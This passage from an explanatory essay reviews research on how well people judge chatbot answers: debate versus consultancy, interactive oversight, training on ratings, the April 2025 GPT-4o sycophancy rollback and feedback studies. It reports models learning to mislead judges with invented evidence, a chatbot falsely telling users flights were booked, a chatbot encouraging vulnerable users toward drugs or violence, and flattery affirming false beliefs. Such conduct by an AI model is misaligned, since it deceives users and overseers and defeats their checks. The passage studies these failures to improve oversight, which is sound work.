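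In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made a fairer comparison by letting the consultant choose which answer to defend, a setup called open consultancy. Their judges were weaker AI models, not people. Recchia and colleagues report that debate did not consistently make these judges more accurate overall than open consultancy did. Debate helped them when the stronger model was wrong but made them less accurate when it was right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

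This is a serious objection if the question is whether debate would give users more right answers, but it matters less for ratings. A developer wants to know whether raters respond differently to right and wrong answers, and an experiment in which half the answers are wrong measures this without rewarding people for agreeing with everything. On that measure, debate has a real advantage because it helps people most when the model is wrong.

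Judges in the consultancy experiments may even have done better than ordinary users would, because they knew the consultant could well be lying and questioned him accordingly. A developer might also train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, and none of the human consultants had been trained that way. Fabien Roger, who coined the term "open consultancy" in 2024, had in mind a harder test that uses a consultant with such training.

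### Newer models and human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading a debate or talking to a single AI consultant. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy, especially among people with mainstream views. Among participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and 9.9% with a debate.

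*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people who weren't experts in the topics. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one about a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

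Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among those who questioned a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no better than tossing a coin. But the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, which a rough calculation suggests is too few to show that the final scores really differ.

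When half the answers are wrong, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so these results can go on the same scale as the earlier ones.

| Questions | Experts | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 2023 | One person | 74% | 0.48 |
| Stories, 2023 | Two people debating | 84% | 0.68 |
| Stories, 2023 | GPT-4 alone | 80% | 0.60 |
| Stories, 2023 | GPT-4 debating itself | 78% | 0.56 |
| Science and technology, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 49% | about 0 |
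| Science and technology, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 debating itself | 58% | 0.15 |

Newer models may be much better at misleading people, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Judges of the story questions started with no opinion and could ask for genuine quotations, while many of the people judging science questions held a false belief and had nothing to check the arguments against. The difference in evidence may matter a great deal for chatbot users, who often see claims without evidence they can verify.

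Carro and colleagues found that asking non-expert judges how confident they were, and combining their votes, could produce more accurate judgments. Participants who read debates were right in 61.3% of their judgments, but in 75% of those where they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments were that confident. When the researchers grouped participants and gave more weight to the more confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In a separate condition, letting people discuss the question among themselves after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

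Confidence may be a better guide to accuracy after a debate than after a conversation with a single chatbot, so these results don't show that a developer could rely on asking users how sure they are. The debate judges had read the case against each answer. Participants in the 2022 experiment had heard from only one model, and combining their votes produced near-certainty in many wrong answers.

Any of these methods may become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared four kinds of oversight, set up as games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system it oversaw, but all four succeeded less often as that system grew stronger.

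### Making small choices instead of judging the result

Debate helps people judge a finished answer. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) try to involve people earlier, while an AI system is planning a piece of software. Someone who can't program may be unable to tell whether a finished website is good, but can still say whether visitors should have to log in.

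The system starts with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", and breaks the project into a tree of smaller decisions. For each decision, users choose from or rank the options it offers, or answer that they don't care or don't know. The system uses their choices to adjust the remaining questions, then writes a requirements document for programmers or another AI system to build from.

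To test the method, the researchers wrote detailed requirements based on real websites and measured what share of them appeared in the final document. With GPT-5, the share was 67%, compared with 50% when the user and the model talked freely. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 55% instead of 36%, a relative improvement of 54% and the largest of the three models tested. But Gemini scored 46% when asked for the document with no conversation at all, so talking freely had made its documents worse. The method's relative improvement over that 46% is about 19%.

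Most of the users were simulated by a language model that had been given the complete requirements, so it could always recognize which option matched them. Real people often don't know what they want until they see it. The only real user was a hired non-expert who worked on ten projects. The documents improved as that person answered more questions, but results from one user can't show how well the method would work for others.

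The main test also covered only whether the document asked for the right things, but a website can have every feature its owner asked for and still leak customers' passwords. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully study supervision of the code itself, and that their method isn't meant for safety-critical work.

Still, the "don't know" option is sensible and could work elsewhere. A user with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can't report that an answer was clear but that he doesn't know if it is right. An extra button would help only if people recognized their own uncertainty, and participants in several of these experiments were confident and wrong.

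### Would an ordinary asker do better or worse?

In one study by Recchia and colleagues, people spent about seven minutes per question, and in the other about 20. Most chatbot users take less time than that to judge an answer, which suggests that they would catch fewer errors. But lack of time was not the only obstacle, since the freelancers still scored no higher than the model after 20 minutes of research.

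The participants also earned money. Those who talked to GPT-3.5 got £18.16 for a little over an hour, and the freelancers got $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48. People who ask a chatbot a question aren't paid to check the reply, so again one would expect them to do worse. But the difference may be small. Telling some participants about a possible £6 bonus had no detectable effect on their answers, and at least one freelancer handed the work to somebody else despite being paid.

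Participants were probably more suspicious than ordinary users because the researchers had told them, as part of the task, that the model would sometimes be wrong. The judges in the consultancy experiments had even more reason for doubt. A chatbot may carry a general notice that it can make mistakes, but someone who sees the same notice under every answer has little reason to doubt any particular one. Without a pointed warning, askers would probably approve more wrong answers, but they might also reject fewer right ones, so it's unclear how much J would change.

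In most of these experiments, participants also had the advantage of choosing between two answers, knowing that one was right. If the man on warfarin had to choose between "Yes, take it with food" and "No, it could cause bleeding with your warfarin", he would know to look into the bleeding risk. A chatbot normally gives one answer, so he has to think of the alternative himself.

The choice of questions tends to overstate how poorly people judge chatbot answers. Recchia and colleagues deliberately picked subjects that few people know, and Bowman and colleagues removed the two participants who knew too much. Real users also ask questions whose answers they can check, so the experiments are weak evidence about the average chatbot rating and better evidence about ratings of answers in unfamiliar fields.

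Higher stakes could make people better or worse at judging answers. A participant who gets a question about surgery wrong loses at most a bonus, while a patient could lose his health. Fear might lead the patient to check the answer with a pharmacist. But he may also badly want a particular answer, unlike a participant judging a point of contract law.

Finally, participants had to judge every question, while askers choose whether to leave a rating. As in the toy model, this could make ratings more or less informative, depending on whether people who can check an answer are more likely to rate it. None of these experiments both let participants skip questions and measured who did.

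## What happens when developers train or release models by user ratings?

In the experiments described so far, people judged a model that did not change in response. Training on ratings changes the model, so later raters see different answers. If raters often approve wrong answers that sound right, training could make the model give more of them.

### How training could make errors more convincing

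The feared process has five steps:

1. The chatbot writes several answers to the same question. Some are right, and some are more convincing than others.
2. Raters who can't tell which answers are right approve the convincing ones.
3. The reward model learns to predict these verdicts, so it gives convincing answers high scores.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The chatbot's remaining errors are now more convincing, so the next raters approve more of them.

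This can happen without any developer intending it. Wen and colleagues call the result "unintended sophistry" to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to deceive.

The toy model helps show when the process would do harm. On the topic where 10% of raters can check the answer, suppose a more convincing style raises approval from 80% to 90% among those who can't.

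| Share of raters who approve | Plain style | Convincing style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 81% | 90% |
| Wrong answer | 73% | 82% |

Users approve a convincing wrong answer slightly more often than a plain right one, but they approve a convincing right answer most often. So if the chatbot can find the right answer, training still pushes it weakly toward accuracy. If it can't, it can get more approval only by making the wrong answer more convincing, which raises the share of wrong answers that users approve from 73% to 82%.

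Training on user ratings can also push a chatbot away from an accurate answer it could have given if that answer is unwelcome, as a correct "no" would have been to the man on warfarin.

### An experiment with real judges

Wen and colleagues tested two small models to see whether this happens. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

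The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. The other used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and choose between two models' answers. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

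Hired readers and students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
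| Wrong answers approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, readers judged its answers less accurately than a coin toss would have. With the general reward model, the share of correct answers stayed at about half, but J, which measures how much the readers' verdicts reveal about correctness, fell from an already low 0.18 or so to roughly 0.04.

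Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the case, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible judges didn't cause the decline either. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

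The judges' comments suggest how the trained models fooled them. Before training, the reading model often supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, it made up quotations full of economic statistics about open-access publishing, and one judge cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

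The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students had to rely more on their own tests, and the model's wrong programs often passed those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

### The missing story

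Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this result may come from mistakes in the setup. Their first attempt to reproduce the reading results, without human judges, seemed to work, because the reward went up during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

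They found that the code cut each story to about 480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the stories averaged about 5,000. They asked GPT-4o to compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story.

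Under these conditions, the model usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so training could do little except make the argument sound more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

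They also tested how much of the improvement came from access to the story. With the newer model but the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, so that access made a very large difference. But even with the cuts, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The slight decline in the original experiment may therefore have depended on the older model or on other details of the setup.

The rerun covered only one of the three cases, the reading task with the general reward model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training with the task-specific reward model, though they expect the same problem there because that model didn't see the story either. They also did not retrain the programming model, but they found that about 30% of the programming problems were too long for the space allowed, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that students found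 hard to read.

The researchers did not repeat the human study with the repaired model, so nobody knows whether people would be better or worse at judging its errors. Its accuracy rose, but its remaining errors could still have become more convincing.

The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long text. They added that cutting long texts is common in training. They still call the result unintended, but accept that others might define that differently. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentioned neither the cuts nor the missing story, and that a developer would normally treat both as serious bugs. They still find the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

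The criticism doesn't change the finding that human judges approved 65.1% of the wrong answers from one of the trained models. But it badly weakens the claim that standard training produces such models, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no means of answering.

The case most relevant to user ratings lies between the two experiments. A modern chatbot, unlike the small model with the cut stories, can often find the right answer. But many of the people asking can't recognize it, whereas the reward model with the full story presumably often could. In the toy model, a chatbot in this position still gains by being right, but so little that other influences can outweigh the gain. Neither experiment measured the effect of training in this case.

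### Hired annotators and users

In both experiments, models were trained on the judgments of people who had not asked the questions, or on a substitute for those judgments. The Chatbot Arena votes came from people who wrote their own prompts, but they were used to build a general reward model, which then scored answers to other questions.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from either hired annotators or users gives a model an incentive to mislead people. But they think the difference between the two is important, and say that the cases of this in actual products came from user feedback.

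Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain why users may be easier to exploit than annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages often reveal what he believes and hopes to hear, and he then rates the answer himself. The difference is smaller when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, because their messages can reveal the same things.

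This argument is mainly about flattery and manipulation, and it doesn't show that annotators are better at recognizing factual errors. An annotator with three minutes and no knowledge of pharmacology might approve the ibuprofen reply as readily as the man on warfarin did, though she wouldn't have his back pain as a reason to hope for a "yes". The main advantage of hiring people is that the developer can choose them, which it can't do with users. It can send the question to a pharmacist and give her the drug label and enough time to check the reply.

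### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot learns from users who sometimes reward bad behavior. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot, a small Llama model, on the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.

One of the four situations closely resembles asking a question when you can't check the answer. A user wants to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A real traveler would eventually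 discover that he had no ticket, but only after rating the reply.

In another situation, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. The researchers set up the experiment so that only 2% of users approved of replies encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the others sensible advice. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report that other cues also worked.

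A developer who looked at average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language hardly detected it either. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem:

- They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training. This did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when such examples made up 75% of the data.
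- They had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes. But the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

The study used simulated users, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They concede that one situation, in which users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic. The study therefore shows what a chatbot can learn from such ratings, but not how often real users give them. Williams and colleagues cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but the later criticism by Chandna and colleagues has weakened that support. Carroll co-wrote both the criticism and the study with simulated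 users.

### Learning to say goodbye

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot at Meta on real users' reactions. They made three versions, all rewarded for helpfulness and safety, that differed only in how much weight training also gave to the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. They tested each version on users with at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
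|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was real but small, about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The version that users liked best also had the lowest helpfulness score. That score came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, so by this measure annotators would have liked that version least.

The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often because users tended to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye when the user had only just said hello. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

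A rise in subtle factual errors would be much harder to notice and count than too many goodbyes. Han and colleagues saw that people gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but the reward model trained on those hearts seemed poor at telling factual answers from nonfactual ones. Training on its scores would therefore do little to make answers more accurate. The results cover hearts, helpfulness and safety, so they don't show whether the most popular version also made more factual mistakes.

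### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

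The company doesn't put a figure on how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. Lambert suspects that the reward model for thumbs ratings was too easy to exploit, since training with several rewards tends to improve whichever is easiest to raise.

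User ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. These users preferred its responses and were more likely to return each day, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the company chose favorable numbers over the impressions of a few experienced people, and later called this the wrong decision.

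Users began complaining almost immediately. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, two days after the update reached everyone, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it.

This is strong evidence that ratings can favor a worse model, both in training and in pre-release tests. It is weaker evidence that people can't judge the answers to their own questions, because the fault was flattery rather than factual error. Nobody needed special knowledge to recognize it, and many users did so within a weekend.

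It is less clear why the A/B tests missed this. Flattery may please the person who receives it but look absurd to other people. A user may press thumbs-up when a chatbot calls his business plan brilliant, while thousands of people laugh at a screenshot of the same reply to someone else. The tests also measured the average user's response, while the complaints came from the most vocal users.

A less obvious fault, such as worse advice on drug interactions, might not have caused a backlash and, as in the toy model, might hardly have changed the ratings.

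Flattery can also include factual errors. ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. The claim was very welcome, and he had no easy way to judge it himself, though a mathematician could have corrected him. They don't say that he was using the version OpenAI withdrew. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the March version that replaced it was also too sycophantic.

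Afterward, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even when the A/B results looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with faults that users discover later, such as a flight that was never booked, but it won't help with those they never discover, such as the bad advice about the pill that prevents strokes.

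### How Claude users rated conversations that could mislead them

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in conversations with Claude. They asked whether a conversation could distort users' beliefs about reality, lead them to adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or get them to act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't see whether harm followed.

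According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 of roughly 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 had severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that everyday coincidences proved that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. Milder cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three types.

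In the researchers' separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did the conversations mentioned earlier in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were low when users seemed to regret acting on Claude's advice or judgments. For instance, some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then told Claude that the message hadn't sounded like them.

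The data fit the explanation that people approve of misleading answers until the consequences reveal the mistake, but the method may have produced part of the pattern. The classifier recognized false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to press thumbs-up anyway. It often recognized harmful actions from expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down.

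The study also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues note that each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the misleading part. Many of the distorted beliefs were about what other people were thinking, which an expert couldn't have looked up. The results are therefore better evidence that people like having their beliefs confirmed than that they overlook errors about things like drug doses.

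Potentially disempowering conversations made up a growing share of the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, but one of their possible explanations matters for any use of ratings. As models improve, users have fewer obvious failures to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the feedback. If so, a developer who keeps training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may gradually be training on fewer reports of plain failure and more reactions to answers with no visible fault.

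Sharma and colleagues also examined a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. If the reward model favored disempowering answers, as users did in the thumbs data, it should have chosen them more often when there were more answers to choose from. The share of disempowering choices hardly changed. An automated grader decided which answers were disempowering, and its mistakes may have hidden a small effect. But the result suggests that a reward model trained with broader aims need not reproduce the bias in users' ratings, although this one didn't make disempowering answers less common either.

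## What can the person asking judge better than an expert?

If a developer ignored users and had experts grade the answers, the experts would lack some information that the users have. Suppose the man on warfarin had typed only "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" A pharmacist reviewing the exchange would see a normal dose and sensible advice about food, and would probably approve the reply, because only the man knows he takes warfarin.

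People asking a question know what they meant by it, their own circumstances, whether they understood the answer and, later, whether the advice worked. A reviewer usually has to guess at all of these. For example, a physician reviewing an answer can easily miss that a patient won't understand it, because the physician understands every word.

### An answer that an expert might approve

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, describe a real case from India. A user wanted to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises, which work several muscle groups at once. The researchers had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate the safety of the advice from 1 to 7. It gave a 6 and mentioned only a minor risk of injury from poor form. When they added a profile compiled from the user's earlier conversations, which mentioned surgery on the small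 intestine, Gemini rated the same advice 1 because heavy lifting could cause a hernia at the incision or an internal tear.

No clinician rated this conversation, but a personal trainer who saw only the request and the reply would have had little reason to object either. Whether the user could do better depends on what the surgeon had told them. A patient told not to lift anything heavy would see at once that the advice was unsuitable. Otherwise, the patient would be like the man on warfarin, who has the crucial fact but doesn't know it matters. In that case, neither the patient nor the trainer could catch the mistake alone, but they might well catch it by talking to each other.

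Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared a model's risk ratings with and without the user's profile for 5,657 health conversations from four countries. Of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile, 25.8% were rated high-risk with it. Only 6% to 10% of the high-risk conversations, depending on the country, changed in the other direction. These ratings are estimates of risk, not records of harm, and the conversations that came with a profile were already riskier than average.

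Telling the chatbot more about the user helps only partly. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) added up to five facts about an invented user to each question. One version used facts that people said they would be likely to mention, and the other used facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. A model again rated the answers, and neither version fully closed the gap between its ratings with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances.

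### People judging their own searches

Search engine research provides better evidence that people have an advantage in judging results for their own questions. In *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, Chouldechova and Mease (2013) asked paid assessors to contribute searches they had made for personal reasons. The assessors then compared two pages of results for each search. The researchers had made one page worse on average, for example by moving lower-ranked results up. Each assessor judged their own searches and some of other people's, and nothing on the screen showed which were which.

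In all five experiments of this kind, assessors favored the better page more strongly when the search was their own, although the difference was statistically significant in only three. In one experiment, establishing which page was better would have required 191 people judging their own searches, or 322 judging other people's. In another, both groups would have needed 60 people.

The outsiders in this study were randomly assigned assessors, not experts. The quality of a search result also depends largely on how well it fits what the searcher wanted, which the searcher knows best. Even a page that fits perfectly can contain false information.

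Outsiders also miss things when they read other people's conversations with chatbots. In *Online vs Offline* (2024), outside raters barely agreed with each other, and their ratings didn't show differences between four social chatbots that had appeared in the users' own ratings. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found that outside raters sometimes overlooked users' annoyance at impolite or out-of-date replies.

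### Do users' complaints help to fix answers?

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the chats they annotated, and reported that training on such feedback improved models. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked more narrowly whether showing a model a user's complaint about an answer helps it repair that answer.

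The researchers took 1,000 real complaints about chatbot answers and had a model revise each answer twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Another model then checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem. They did this with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B.

They also ran a version with planted errors. A model took good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and inserted four kinds of error: reversing cause and effect, removing a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, and reversing a logical condition. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts might lose the word "inactive" and delete every account. The same model then wrote a short complaint in the style of a hurried user, explaining how to fix the error.

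| Share of problems resolved | Without the feedback | With the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% |

The researchers then asked a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. For real complaints, it preferred the large model's revision made without feedback 55% of the time and the one made with feedback 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. Because both revisions might have fixed the problem, the researchers also looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. For real complaints, Gemini chose that revision in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. For planted errors, it chose that revision in 55% of cases for the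 large model and 81% for the small one.

Part of the explanation seems to be style. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge tended to favor polished answers. Models were also worse at judging errors they couldn't fix without help. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on errors it could repair without help, and 72% on errors it could repair only after reading the complaint. This is much the same difficulty askers have, and it means a developer can't simply replace users' complaints with a model's opinion.

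### Why an earlier study found the feedback noisy

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had found less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They collected complaints from two public sets of conversations with older chatbots and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, some using the complaint and some from scratch. A reward model that could see the complaint preferred the answers that used it in only 48% of comparisons for one set and 44% for the other. When the model saw only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

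They also trained two small models on the new answers, which made use of the complaints. Compared with models trained on answers written from scratch, these scored higher on a test of short questions in three of four cases, but lower on a test of longer and more complex requests in all four.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that Liu and colleagues were misled by the kind of bias they found in their own judge. This is plausible, since both of Liu's tests relied on models to grade the answers. But the studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed those that concerned only the person making them, which was more than half, while Liu and colleagues kept them.

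If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, a vegan version will suit them better. But a reward model given only the original request could reasonably score that version lower. A chatbot trained on many such examples would learn to guess at wishes that nobody had expressed. Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain the poor results on complex requests, which usually state clearly what the user wants. Their method of finding feedback was also imprecise, and about 39% of the messages it flagged in their stricter test weren't feedback.

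Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised only individual answers. They expect their findings to hold for training, but didn't test this. Both studies could therefore be right, because a complaint may be very useful for fixing one person's answer but bad for training a model that answers everyone. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes separating these uses by splitting each message into parts and deciding which should change the model's default behavior and which should apply only under certain conditions.

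Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used to pin the answer the asker had accepted to the top of the page, but now sorts answers by readers' votes. The asker knows which answer solved his problem, but the next reader's problem may be slightly different.

### The problems users don't notice

The real complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied cover only problems that users noticed. A satisfied man on warfarin wouldn't appear in their data, so the 89% doesn't show how well feedback deals with errors like the one he missed. The planted errors don't show this either, because the model that wrote the complaints had also planted the errors, so it could name them in a way the man couldn't, as in "you forgot about the bleeding risk".

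Complaints also helped less when they were less specific. Those that explained the fix raised the success rate by about 9 points for the large model and 32 for the small one. Those that only identified the problem raised it by about 6 and 17 points, and those that said only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 and 10. The last kind is the closest to a thumbs-down, except that the simulated user was always right.

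The results for real complaints are also less certain than they appear in the table. The checking model decided whether a revision had done what the user asked, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that had read the user's request. A revision that gave in to a mistaken user would count as a success, which is why Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the measure an approximation. When people made the same check on 63 real cases, their agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. The finding that the judge was right in only 34% of cases relies on the same checks, so it is less certain too. The 55% for planted errors is more reliable, but still poor.

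The problems users notice often involve things only they know. *LiveAsset* (2026) examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified something for a coding agent, and 58.9% of those messages stated a preference, a specification or some missing context. In *PersonaForge* (2026), about 7,000 corrections concerned an AI agent losing track of context, and only 316 concerned made-up information. The lower count could mean that users encountered little made-up information or that they missed most of it.

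*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 12 responses in a sample of 50 made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Twice, a user picked the answer with the most mistakes. But a user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the chatbot until they caught it inventing something.

### Complaints and approval

A complaint usually contains more information than approval. Someone can object to an answer after finding one thing wrong with it, but to vouch for it they would have to rule out every serious mistake. A written complaint also gives other people something specific to check, which a thumbs-up doesn't. If the man's wife reads the reply and types "he's on warfarin, isn't that dangerous?", a pharmacist can answer her in a minute.

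Even without a written comment, a thumbs-down tends to be more informative than a thumbs-up because it is rarer. In the toy model's harder topic, users approve 81% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones. Suppose the chatbot is instead right 95% of the time. A thumbs-up then raises the chance that the answer is right from 95% to about 95.5%, while a thumbs-down raises the chance that it is wrong from 5% to about 7%. The second change is proportionally larger, but 93% of the rejected answers are still right. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which may well be true, but the problem need not be a factual error.

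Praise can even be a misleading sign of an answer's quality. In one of their two sets of conversations, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests followed by praise were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. Users praised the chatbot to encourage it to do something harmful.

Complaints about facts call for more caution than complaints that the answer wasn't what the user wanted. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at real conversations in which ChatGPT clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user had said, and counted how often the users who replied raised an objection.

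| Share of users who objected | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT disagreed with them | 19% | 24% |
| ChatGPT agreed with them | 7% | 12% |

Users objected more often to correct disagreement than to mistaken agreement. If an objection counts as a rejection, J is only about 0.05 in each row. The true figure may be higher, since a model decided which positions were correct. When a different model judged a sample of the disagreements, users had objected to 14% of the ones it marked correct and 27% of the ones it marked incorrect.

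### What to trust a rating on

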